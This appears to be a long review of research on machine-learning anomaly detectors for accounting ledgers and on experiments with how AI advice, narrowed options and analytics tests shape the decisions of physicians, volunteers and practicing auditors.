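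On the largest ledger, the nearest-neighbor detector found 34 anomalies among the 100 entries it ranked highest, about a third as many as PCA, but they covered at least two kinds. The fair-share score gave credit for at most 20 anomalies of each kind. The three detectors that found the most anomalies could reach that limit for one kind and get very little credit for the others, so they scored at most 0.226, compared with at least 0.284 for the nearest-neighbor detector.

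| Ledger size (postings) | Most hits in first 100 | Its fair-share score | Highest fair-share score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,461 | Nearest neighbor, 40 | 0.57 | Variational autoencoder, 0.65 |
| 5,080 | Nearest neighbor, 29 | 0.29 | Autoencoder, 0.38 |
| 17,505 | Nearest neighbor, 42 | 0.31–0.32 | Nearest neighbor, 0.31–0.32 |
| 279,975 | PCA and both autoencoders, 98 | 0.20–0.23 | Nearest neighbor, 0.28–0.34 |

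The leading detector changed on three of the four ledgers, and not always in the same direction. On the two smallest, the nearest-neighbor detector had the most hits but found hardly any unseen accounts, probably because an unseen account changes only two columns by 1 each. That adds about 1.4 to the distance from an otherwise identical posting, while an extreme amount can lie many standard deviations away. The autoencoders found every unseen account on these two ledgers, but there were only four or six, which left plenty of places for other kinds of anomaly.

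The result for the largest ledger depends on the cap and the weights. A plain average of the share found of each kind would have kept PCA and the autoencoders in front, because unseen accounts were among the smallest groups, so each hit counted for more. Gronewald and colleagues also drew 300 random sets of weights, with each weight between half and twice its value under equal weighting. The new leader on the largest ledger stayed first in 63% of them, compared with 91% and 89% for the leaders on the two smallest ledgers. For the two larger ledgers, the researchers had kept only averages over five runs, which can make a detector's hits look more evenly spread than they are in any one run.

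A more practical reason to prefer the mixed list is that using the whole review budget on unseen accounts wastes the auditor's time, even with a precision of 98%. The largest ledger had just 24 regular accounts, so anyone who counted how often each account occurred would find the 336 unseen ones in seconds.

The planted anomalies may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Few fraudsters, for example, would open 336 accounts and use each once. When the researchers made the extreme amounts and payment periods milder, the nearest-neighbor detector performed worse throughout. In one series on the ledger of 17,505 postings, its hits fell from 83 to 47 per 100. The real ledgers presumably also contain some genuine errors, but nobody had labeled them, so flagging one counted as a false alarm.

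### Rare entries are mostly innocent

The fifth ledger is artificial and public, so other researchers can check the results. It covers two years at a fictional garden-tools trader and has 102,429 journal entries. Of these, 850 are marked as one of eight types, such as a weekend posting, a high cash payment or a payment through a shadow bank account. The ledger's creators defined these types without the benchmark in mind, but Gronewald was one of those creators, so this isn't an independent replication.

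Most detectors did badly here. PCA, two simpler detectors and both autoencoders from the largest client ledger each had 96 to 99 legitimate entries on seldom-used accounts, such as wages, rent and utilities, among their first 100. A company pays rent only twelve times a year, so the entry is statistically rare, but it is of no interest to an auditor. Schreyer and colleagues had described the same problem with rule-based tests, which raise false alarms over reversals, provisions and year-end adjustments. *AuditCopilot* (2025) points out that models trained on structured fields may lack the context to tell a risky outlier from a harmless one, and explores language models as an alternative.

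An autoencoder that learns a numerical code for each account, instead of using one-hot columns, found the most anomalies in the first 100 places, with an average of 40. But its three runs, which differed only in their random starting point, found 19, 37 and 64. Two teams using the same tool on the same client could therefore get quite different lists. An auditor who has to justify the selection to an inspector would want to fix the starting point and record it.

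Among each detector's 1,000 top-ranked entries, the nearest-neighbor detector had the most hits, 215, covering six of the eight markings. A histogram detector, which scores each field separately by how rare its value is, had only 67 hits but covered seven. The nearest-neighbor detector reached its seventh marking just one entry past that cutoff, at rank 1,001, but didn't reach the eighth until rank 4,641. The histogram detector had covered all eight by rank 1,386.

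Fair-share type recall did not show this difference. At both 100 and 1,000 entries, it ranked the nine detectors in the same order as precision did, so a firm choosing a tool would also need to know how far down the list each kind of anomaly first appears. A firm could split the entries it reviews between two detectors with different strengths, but the researchers did not test combinations.

### Errors that lie between entries

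The "cross-linked clearing" marking took the longest to appear. A clearing entry settles an earlier one, as a payment settles an invoice. In 20 cases, the clearing entry referred to an unrelated transaction. Each of these entries can look ordinary by itself, and someone can see the error only by comparing the entry with the transaction it refers to.

The researchers trained another model on the correct answers, which no auditor would have, to see whether the detectors or the data were at fault. Its top 100 rows included 83 anomalies, but its top 1,000 included none of the 20 cross-linked clearings. Like the detectors, it scored one row at a time. The researchers then tried a much simpler method, counting how many of three fields (user, text and gross amount) differed between each clearing entry and its original. Ranking by this count put all 20 clearings in the top 1,000, along with 92% of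 the anomalous weekend postings, most of which the detectors had also missed.

They added this comparison after seeing the main results. It succeeds partly because the same user normally books both the invoice and the payment in the artificial ledger, whereas many real companies require two different people. Comparing entries should still be necessary in real ledgers. *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025) describes work that represents entries as a graph rather than rows in a table, which could preserve the connections between entries if the graph joins each payment to its invoice. Gronewald and colleagues recommend that, until detectors use such links, auditors keep rule-based tests that follow documents from one entry to the next.

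### When the detector learns from the reviewer

An audit team learns which flags were right as it works through the list, and feeding those answers back into the tool seems sensible. The benchmark tested this with a simulated auditor who read 100 entries in four rounds of 25, correctly labeling each entry as normal or anomalous and receiving a new ranking between rounds.

The first ranking came from the autoencoder with learned account codes. After that, a related network represented each entry as a point and scored it by its distance *d* from a central point. Training minimized a total penalty, to which each entry contributed

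d² if it was unread or labeled normal, and about 1/d² if it was labeled anomalous.

Normal entries therefore moved toward the center, and known anomalies moved away from it. Entries that resembled a known anomaly also tended to move outward, so they ranked higher in the next round.

On the public ledger, feedback raised the average number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3. Type coverage rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 of the eight markings, and fair-share type recall from 0.22 to 0.23. Retraining changes the ranking even without labels, so the researchers also ran the procedure with the labels withheld. Without them, it found an average of 40.3 anomalies and 3.3 markings, which suggests that the extra anomalies were found because of the labels.

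| Run | Hits, original ranking | Hits, retrained without labels | Hits, retrained with labels | Largest group with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 61 | 71 | 60 shadow bank account |
| 2 | 37 | 35 | 64 | 58 high amount |
| 3 | 64 | 25 | 70 | 55 shadow bank account |

In every run, most hits were of a single kind that the original list already contained. The third run ended with less variety than it started with, as high amounts fell from 46 hits to 9 and shadow bank accounts took their place. No run found any high cash payments, delayed entries, weekend postings or cross-linked clearings, which together make up 450 of the 850 anomalies.

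The auditor can label only the entries that the detector has ranked near the top. If those include several shadow bank payments and no weekend postings, the network learns more about shadow bank payments and nothing about weekend postings. A firm that monitored the tool by the share of its flags that were correct would see that share rise from 40% to 68%. The firm might well rely on the tool more, even though the tool was still missing the same kinds of anomaly.

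Three runs on one artificial ledger are weak evidence for a general rule. Feedback added between 17 and 49 hits on the client ledgers, but the researchers did not record which kinds of hits these were. They suggest that a tool should deliberately include entries unlike those the auditor has already reviewed. This would reduce the number of hits in the short run, by an amount nobody has yet measured.

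The simulated auditor also never made a mistake. A real auditor who wrongly cleared a fraudulent entry would teach the network to rank similar frauds lower. No people took part in any of these detector tests, so the hit counts are what an auditor who made no mistakes could find. The tests did not measure whether auditors act on the flags they see.

### Combining rules with a detector

The earlier study by Gronewald and colleagues of the garden-tools trader tested whether a detector could reduce false alarms from auditors' rules. It used a one-year ledger with 51,076 entries and 573 planted anomalies. The four rules together flagged 10,592 entries.

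The most successful detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the data at random and treats an entry as anomalous if a few divisions separate it from the rest. The researchers combined it with the rules in two ways. One kept only the entries that both the rules and the detector flagged. The other gave the detector the results of the rules as extra columns and used its output alone.

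| Method | Entries flagged | Anomalies found | False alarms | Anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 10,592 | 573 | 10,019 | 0 |
| Isolation forest alone | 6,100 | 554 | 5,546 | 19 |
| Flagged by both | 1,768 | 554 | 1,214 | 19 |
| Rule results as extra columns | 2,454 | 573 | 1,881 | 0 |

Keeping only the overlap reduced the number of entries to read by 83% but missed 19 anomalies. Using the rule results as columns found those 19 as well, but required reading 686 more entries, about 36 for each additional anomaly. The extra reading is worthwhile if one of the 19 is a material fraud.

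The rules' perfect score means little, however, because the researchers planted anomalies only among entries that the rules select. The overlap method can never find anything that the rules miss. The version with extra columns can, and it flagged 310 entries that no rule had selected, but in this ledger all of them had to be false alarms.

The detectors are also hard to compare because their lists differed in length. The autoencoder in this study flagged the top 1% of entries, or 511, so it could not have found all 573 anomalies even with a perfect ranking. It found 138, and 27% of the entries it flagged were anomalies, compared with 9% for the isolation forest. In the later benchmark, which counted only the top 100 entries, the isolation forest found an average of about 8 anomalies in the public ledger. A detector whose list of 6,100 entries includes nearly every anomaly can still be of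 little use to an auditor who has time to check only 100.

A team could instead use the rules to select entries and the detector to rank them for reading. Gronewald and colleagues tried this on the public ledger in their later benchmark. The rule for weekends and unusual hours selected 16,493 entries, of which 2.5% were anomalies, so 100 entries drawn at random from the list would contain two or three. The first 100 in the best detector's ranking contained 23. The rule for high cash payments selected 402 entries, and the best detector's first 100 contained 87 anomalies, compared with 47 expected at random. The researchers could identify the best detector only because they knew which entries were anomalies, whereas an audit team would have to choose one in advance. The team would also see shadow bank accounts and cross-linked clearings only by chance, because the ledger's creators had placed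 them without regard to any of the rules.

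## Experiments that change the form of the advice or the options on offer

Someone has to decide how to present a detector's ranking to an auditor. The same model can remove options from the screen, recommend one, list several, warn against some or give no advice. Researchers have compared such designs in experiments with physicians and online volunteers. No auditors or managers took part, so applying the results to accounting involves some guesswork.

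### Keeping only the actions close to the best

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a wildfire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. At each step the player puts out one burning tile while the fire may spread from the others, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end. An AI trained on the game rates each burning tile as a target. The system then fades out the low-rated tiles, which the player can't choose.

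The rule for fading starts by rescaling the AI's values so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. An action *a* stays available if

score(*a*) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. At ε = 0 only the best action remains, so the AI in effect makes the decision. At ε = 1 every action remains and the player is on their own. The formula leaves out a small random boost that the real system adds to every score except the best one, and so does the following example.

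Suppose five tiles are burning. The AI's value for each tile is minus the number of more tiles it expects to burn if the player puts that tile out.

| Tile | AI's value | Rescaled score | Available at ε = 0.10 | Available at ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| B | −21 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| C | −23 | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| D | −28 | 0.60 | No | No |
| E | −40 | 0.00 | No | No |

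The cutoff depends on the worst option as well as the best, so one very bad option can make a strict setting lenient. If E had a value of −120, the scores of B, C and D would rise to 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92, and all three would be available at ε = 0.10 even though their own values hadn't changed.

Players did best with ε at around 0.1. Their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of unaided players and 2.31% higher than that of the AI playing alone. The game takes away a point for each tile that catches fire, so a higher reward means fewer tiles lost. If unaided players lost 100 tiles, the AI alone would lose about 72 and players with narrowed choices about 70. Most of the improvement came from the AI, but saving the last two tiles required a person to choose among actions that the AI rated as nearly equal.

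This design means players don't have to work out when to trust the AI, which people often do badly with ordinary advice. It still needs the right ε, and Straitouri and colleagues designed a search that finds it by trial and error. The search splits the range from 0 to 1 in half, tries the midpoint of each half on a number of games and compares the average rewards. It then drops any interval that is clearly worse, halves the rest and repeats with more games per interval. This works only if similar settings give similar results, since otherwise a good setting could go unnoticed between two bad ones. The random boost ensures that they do, because a tiny change in ε then makes an action only slightly more likely to be removed, whereas without the boost it could suddenly remove the action for every player.

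Since the search covers both ε = 0 and ε = 1, a well-tuned system should do at least as well on average as the person or the AI alone. Tuning it well requires a great many decisions with known results. One search had a budget of 30,000 games, more than the 16,000 that people had played, so the researchers simulated the search from their data. They describe the game as a toy and acknowledge that the result may not generalize.

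### Removing options or only highlighting them

The wildfire game had no version that highlighted the best tiles and left the others available. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) describes an experiment that compared strict and lenient versions of a different task, in which 2,751 people sorted images into 16 categories. An AI that was right 84.8% of the time on its own narrowed the labels to a shorter list. In the strict version, people had to choose from that list. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick any label.

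People were more accurate with the strict version, which had no "Other" option, at every setting worth using. This is surprising, because choosing "Other" is the only way to get an image right when the list omits the correct label. The strict version's advantage must have come from images where the list did contain the correct label and people with the "Other" option were more likely to miss it.

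Adding an "Other" option can reduce overall accuracy even if it causes few errors. Suppose the list contains the correct label for 950 of 1,000 images, and "Other" lets people correctly label half of the remaining 50, or 25 images. If it also leads them to mislabel 3% of the 950, they lose about 28 and do worse overall.

Under the strict version, a person who would have chosen the correct label without help is certain to fail if the list omits it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. An increase in average accuracy can hide this harm. If a person's correct answers rise from 700 to 780 in 1,000 cases, the system may have added 120 correct answers and lost 40. The researchers' method lets a designer cap how often such harm occurs, but with data from two experiments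 they found that reducing harm also reduces accuracy. An audit firm might well accept the lower accuracy if one of the 40 could be a material fraud that the auditor would otherwise have caught.

### One recommendation or several

Designers often expect a list of options to leave more room for a person's own judgment than a single recommendation does. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. For a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 possible treatments with fluids and blood pressure drugs for the next four hours.

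The AI looked up 100 similar past patients and ranked treatments by how many of those who received them had died. On the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions. But its advantage was significantly smaller in complex cases on two of four measures of complexity. The researchers chose six complex cases for the experiment, so the advice was often poor.

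Five experts had rated every treatment without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. Each physician received advice in one randomly assigned form and judged one case without advice.

| Form of advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
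| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference between the observed rates was between a single recommendation and options to avoid (p = 0.002). The single recommendation's leads over no advice (p = 0.077) and over options to consider (p = 0.14) could be chance. The researchers had originally planned to analyze the experts' full seven-point ratings. That analysis found the same difference, but it was barely significant (p = 0.049).

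The experiment therefore doesn't establish that any form of the AI's advice improved decisions. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself.

### Adapting advice

To find out how the physicians managed this, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and blood pressure drugs along the other. They checked whether each physician chose the recommended treatment, an adjacent one or one further away. For example, if the AI advised stopping both, a physician who stopped the fluids but kept one drug chose an adjacent treatment.

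Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without the AI. The increase didn't differ significantly between good and poor advice, which suggests some over-reliance. They chose adjacent treatments about 33% of the time with or without the AI, but this average combines two opposite changes.

| Share choosing an adjacent treatment | Without AI | With one recommendation |
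|---|---|---|
| When the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| When the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The rise under poor advice was not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was (p < 0.001). Under poor advice, adjacent treatments were also optimal much more often than those further away. The physicians seem to have partly corrected weak recommendations.

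A log of accepted and rejected advice would not capture this. It would show an override rate of 73.2%, and a manager might conclude that physicians ignored the tool. The same problem would arise in an audit if software proposed a write-down of $10 million, the auditor had been thinking of $5 million, and the final figure was $8 million. The log would record a rejection even though the weight of advice would be 0.6.

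Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely than the others to report that the AI gave them an initial plan and made them second-guess their own. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But only seven physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation.

The researchers added the analysis of adjacent treatments after collecting the data, and it is based on six patients. Its result may partly reflect where the best treatments happened to lie on the grid. Adapting advice helps if the advice is slightly wrong and a neighboring choice is right, but moving partway toward badly wrong advice is anchoring.

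### Whether a list protects independent judgment

The two less direct forms of advice in the sepsis experiment, lists of options to consider and warnings against treatments, also influenced physicians. Physicians who saw a list chose a treatment on it 38.5% of the time, while unaided physicians chose one of the same treatments 15.6% of the time. When the listed treatments were poor, their share of choices rose from 1.8% without the list to 17.8% with it. When the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

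The number of options on a list can also affect what people choose. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) tested this without AI in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*. They presented 402 American physicians with a case of hip pain and a case of back pain, and asked whether to continue the patient's current plan or choose an alternative. The alternatives were similar anti-inflammatory drugs, picked at random from a longer list. Physicians left the current plan in 44.0% of decisions when offered one alternative and in 62.1% when offered two or more.

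If physicians chose at random, the share choosing an alternative would rise when a second alternative was added, because two of three options would be alternatives instead of one of two. But it would also keep rising with each added option, reaching 80% with four alternatives. In the back pain case, the share was 30.5% with one alternative, 55.2% with two, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. The last three groups had fewer than 70 physicians each, so small differences between them mean little.

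In an earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, which Altinger and colleagues set out to re-examine, a second alternative instead made physicians more likely to stay with the current plan. The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain and may depend on the case. Both experiments are evidence that adding options can change people's judgment. Suppose an audit tool offers four responses to a suspicious entry: "clear", "clear with a note", "clear after asking the client" and "escalate". The auditor can still escalate, but three of the four responses clear the entry.

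Giving people more detailed advice doesn't necessarily help them judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment that added explanations and separate advice for each type of data to an AI's overall recommendation. The share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Nearly all of this gain came from people agreeing with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreeing more often improves results only when the advice is right more than half the time.

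The sepsis experiment found no significant difference between a list and a single recommendation, so it doesn't show that a list is worse. It also doesn't support the claim that listing several options protects people from poor advice.

### Advice that is sometimes missing

Designers can have an AI withhold answers they doubt. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how withholding answers affects people's response to the advice they do get. They analyzed the choices of 455 people who each made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or allocating investments. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then switch, but never learned whether they had been right.

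One group got advice on every decision. The other group got none on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth, when the screen said "No advice available." The researchers had told this group that the AI would give advice when it judged its input beneficial. On the last two decisions, both groups received sound advice on the same terms, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's option.

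| Participants | Switched, AI always advised | Switched, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 with the highest self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups' responses differed significantly (p = 0.016), although the fall among the other 340 participants could be due to chance. How people responded to abstention depended on how expert they thought they were, and their actual accuracy made no detectable difference.

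Abstention appears to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong accepted the AI's advice. When the AI always gave advice, their acceptance rate fell from 56.7% early in the session to 41.4% later. When it sometimes abstained, the rate rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental burden, because self-rated experts reported less of it when they had fewer recommendations to weigh. In their statistical model, however, the lower burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, compared with a raw difference of 15.1, so most of the effect needs another explanation.

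Annoyance is one possible explanation, because in the two decisions where one group got no advice, the AI told the other group to switch to the alternative good option even if their first choice was already fine. The researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but few participants rated themselves as experts.

The advice in this experiment was always correct, so accepting more of it could do no harm. A senior auditor who became more receptive to a tool's advice would also accept more of its errors, unless the tool withheld advice when it was likely to be wrong. The experiment didn't test that kind of withholding because its abstentions were random. The message on the screen also made each abstention obvious, but a journal-testing tool that can't properly assess an entry may give it a low score, which an auditor could mistake for a clean result.

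### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People can abstain too, but in the five experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues they rarely did when an AI's answer was available, even though that answer was usually wrong. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. People then declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

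In three further experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining. In the last experiment, which had 853 participants, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
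| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The AI's answers replaced right answers as well as "I don't know". With money at stake, leaving all six questions blank would have avoided any loss, but these rates imply an average loss of about 39 cents for people who saw the AI's answers and 4 cents for those who didn't.

The researchers had predicted that money would make people more willing to decline, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no evidence that AI weakened it in any of the three experiments. Money raised the rate of declining by no more than about nine percentage points in any of them, with or without AI, and the rate with AI but no money was close to zero. Money also made people consult the AI less. In the fourth of the five experiments, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, it reduced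 the average number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six.

One experiment also asked people how confident they were after each answer. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Even without the AI, people declined only 17% of the questions, far fewer than in the other experiments. The researchers suspected that asking for a confidence rating had encouraged people to guess. An audit form that requires a conclusion and a confidence level for every item might also encourage guessing.

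Nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the AI is usually right. The experiments show that leaving an option open is not enough to make people use it, even when it costs nothing and the alternative is likely to lose them money.

### Audit decisions without an answer key

The evidence for removing options comes from tasks with a known result, where researchers could count the trees left in the forest or check the label on each image. An audit firm could measure accuracy in a similar way when matching invoices to orders, because a later check usually shows who was right. It couldn't do this for the value of a brand, or for a suspicious entry that the auditor cleared and nobody looked at again.

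A firm might tune the system on whatever results it has, such as whether the client accepted a proposed adjustment. The system would then learn to keep the options that clients accept. The search for ε would still work as designed, but it would find the setting that leads to the fewest disputes with clients.

The owner's interests matter for the same reason. In the wildfire game, the system and the player had the same goal, saving trees. In business, whoever defines the scores decides which options count as close to the best. Suppose a brand earns $1 million a year indefinitely, so its value is $1 million divided by the discount rate. A tool scores rates from 8% to 12% by how close they are to the rates management used in the past, and shows the auditor only 8% and 9%, both of which suit management. The auditor is free to choose either, picks 9% as the more cautious, and values the brand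 at $11.1 million. At 12% it would be worth $8.3 million.

None of these narrowing experiments involved an owner with such an interest, so their results are a poor reason to remove options from contested estimates. Highlighting would at least let an auditor choose 12% if they had a reason to. Removing options is easier to justify when they are plain mistakes, such as posting to a closed account, or when the firm can check the results independently.

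A firm can measure how much its system steers people even if it never learns the right answers. The sepsis researchers withheld the AI's advice from each physician in one randomly chosen case. An audit firm could likewise show the full range of options, without scores, in a random share of decisions and compare those choices with the ones made from the tool's narrowed list. If auditors chose rates above 9% in a third of the full-range decisions and never from the narrowed list, the firm would know that the tool was changing its valuations. It would still need other evidence to tell whether the change improved them.

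## Experiments with practicing auditors

Auditors answer to an audit partner and sometimes argue with a client's finance director, pressures that physicians and online volunteers don't face. Accounting researchers have therefore run experiments with practicing auditors. The participants read about an invented client, see what a system or a colleague has put forward, and say what they would do next. Some experiments test whether auditors follow up on flagged items. Others test how much auditors would change a client's figure when their own firm's software produces a different one.

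### A warning sign in someone else's test

An audit data analytic test uses software to show the auditor patterns and exceptions in a company's financial data. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 173 auditors in the Netherlands, who had 4.5 years of experience on average. The auditors judged whether one division's recorded sales were reasonable.

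Most of them used a test with five charts. Four compared sales with earlier years, the budget, the industry and related accounts, and fitted the reported growth. The fifth showed a steep fall in non-financial measures such as staff, floor space and customers. This pattern is a warning sign of fraud because a company that reports higher sales with fewer people and less space may have invented some of those sales, though it may also have become more efficient.

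The charts were the same for everyone who saw them, but the groups read different accounts of who had made them. One group wrote down what data they would use and where they would find it, then read that they had spent many hours developing the test. They also built one of the charts, though not the one with the warning sign. A second group read that a colleague named Sam had developed the test. A third group inherited Sam's test along with a memo listing the hours Sam had spent choosing, collecting and checking the data. Everyone read that the work was about to go over budget and the client's filing deadline was near.

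| Group | Wanted further testing | Raised the warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Developed the test | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the test | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the test with a memo | 34% | 47% |

The last column counts auditors who would investigate the warning sign, ask the client's management about it or tell their own audit manager.

Auditors who inherited the test were less likely to want further testing than those who had developed it (p = 0.01). They were also less likely to raise the warning sign, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, so they are half the usual two-tailed values.

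The *Journal of Accounting Research* published the study in 2025, and its evidence for the memo is mixed. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* quotes Brazel as calling 34% "substantially better" than the result without a memo. But in a group of about 34 auditors, the rise from 26% to 34% is a difference of about three people, and it was not significant (p = 0.21, one-tailed). The memo had a larger and significant effect on the share of auditors who raised the warning sign, which rose from 21% to 47% (p < 0.01, one-tailed). A firm could therefore expect a memo to get more auditors to raise a warning sign, but has less reason to expect more testing.

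### Psychological ownership

Li and colleagues attribute the results to psychological ownership, the feeling that something, or part of it, is one's own. This feeling can come from controlling the thing, knowing it intimately or putting time and effort into it. An auditor who develops a test does all three, while one who inherits it may do none. The memo was meant to supply the knowledge without the control or the effort. Auditors who feel that a test is theirs should also feel more responsible for its results.

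Auditors who had developed the test rated their ownership of it at 4.74 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 3.63 for those who had inherited it (p = 0.06). A statistical analysis was consistent with ownership explaining part of the difference in further testing, but it didn't find the same for the memo. Among the more empathetic auditors, the memo increased the share who would raise the warning sign from 11% to 55%. Among the rest, the share hardly changed, from 33% to 38%. These groups are small, so this is only weak evidence that some people respond to a colleague's effort more than others.

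The groups did not differ significantly in how many auditors noticed the warning sign. Those who noticed it were about equally confident that it deserved investigation, and everyone had about the same confidence in the charts' reliability. The groups did differ in what they did next. Training auditors to read the charts better, or persuading them to trust the tool more, would probably not have removed that difference.

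Another group received no charts and had to find the fall in staff and floor space in the underlying figures. Of these auditors, 53% raised the warning sign, compared with 21% of those who had inherited charts that displayed it. This group spent 42% longer on the data than the auditors who had developed the test, and opened the raw figures 73% more often. The charts saved time, but auditors who inherited them seem to have become less inclined to act.

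The participants estimated that 38% of the analytics they used came from someone else. Practitioners also told the researchers that a central team often runs the first tests on all of a client's transactions, then passes the unusual ones to the audit team. A ranked list of journal entries usually reaches the auditor this way, from people further removed than Sam. Nobody in this experiment worked with such a list, so it is a guess that the effect would be at least as large there. If it is, there is a second reason to let auditors add their own routines to a journal tool, as the garden center's auditor did. Besides finding different entries, they may be more likely to pursue what the tool finds.

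### False alarms and the cost of follow-up

The Dutch auditors had a single warning sign to consider, and it deserved attention, but in practice most flags have an innocent explanation. *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) tested how the rate of false positives, flags on items with nothing wrong, affects how practicing auditors treat a warning sign from a data analytic tool. The auditors showed little skepticism when the rate was higher. Consistently rewarding skepticism made them more skeptical only when the rate was lower.

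Some of this is a sensible use of time. If each follow-up takes two hours and one flag in five is a real misstatement, the team spends ten hours for each misstatement it finds. If only one in fifty is real, it spends a hundred. Following up is still worth it for the firm as long as

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the share of flags that are real, *L* the loss from missing a misstatement and *c* the cost of a follow-up. With a loss of $100,000 and a cost of $400, the firm should follow up on any flag with more than a 0.4% chance of being real. Both tools pass easily.

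Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found that evaluators reward audit staff whose skepticism uncovers a misstatement, but penalize staff who show the same appropriate skepticism and find nothing. The result replicated an earlier study. The researchers also tried to reduce the effect, but failed.

To see how this could discourage follow-up, imagine that finding a misstatement earns a junior auditor 10 points in a performance review and a fruitless search costs 1 point. The expected gain is

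10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1,

which is positive only if *p* is above about 9%. The auditor gains on average by following up on flags from the first tool (20% real) and loses by following up on flags from the second (2% real), even though the firm benefits from both.

In the experiment by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, rewards didn't help when false positives were more common. Penalties for finding nothing are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, because rewarding every well-judged follow-up regardless of the result would remove the penalty, and the false-positive rate should then matter much less. The auditors may have stopped believing the flags, or thought the reward too small for so much work.

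Reviewers outside the team can further discourage auditors from relying on software. The Journal of Accountancy describes two experiments in which audit partners and managers with experience as reviewers assessed a hypothetical audit. They rated its quality lower when the team had used data analytics than when it had used traditional methods, although both gave the same assurance. The researchers attribute this to the "effort heuristic", a tendency to judge quality by the amount of work involved. An auditor who expects this reaction from a reviewer has a reason to repeat by hand what the software has already done.

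Barr-Pulliam and colleagues recommend calibrating tools to reduce false positives. Stricter tools usually miss more anomalies, but they can still be worth using. In the garden-tools ledger, keeping only the entries that both the rules and a detector flagged cut the list from 10,592 entries to 1,768, and the anomalies on it from 573 to 554. If auditors properly followed up on 10% of the long list and 30% of the short one, they would catch about 57 and 166 anomalies, respectively. Those percentages are invented, but they show why testing a detector without people can favor the wrong tool, since auditors may catch a smaller share of the anomalies on a longer list.

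### A second opinion from a machine

An AI system's estimate can directly contradict the client's, whereas a flag only prompts the auditor to look further. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which auditors proposed smaller adjustments to a client's estimate when the contrary evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

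*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working version of the study, describes the case given to 170 auditors from the four largest firms, who had about four years of experience. They were auditing a bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that borrowers won't repay. The allowance depended on the value of the property securing the loans, and the appraisals were out of date. The audit firm had updated them with three price indices, while the bank's management had used only the two that gave the highest values. According to the firm's figures, the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million.

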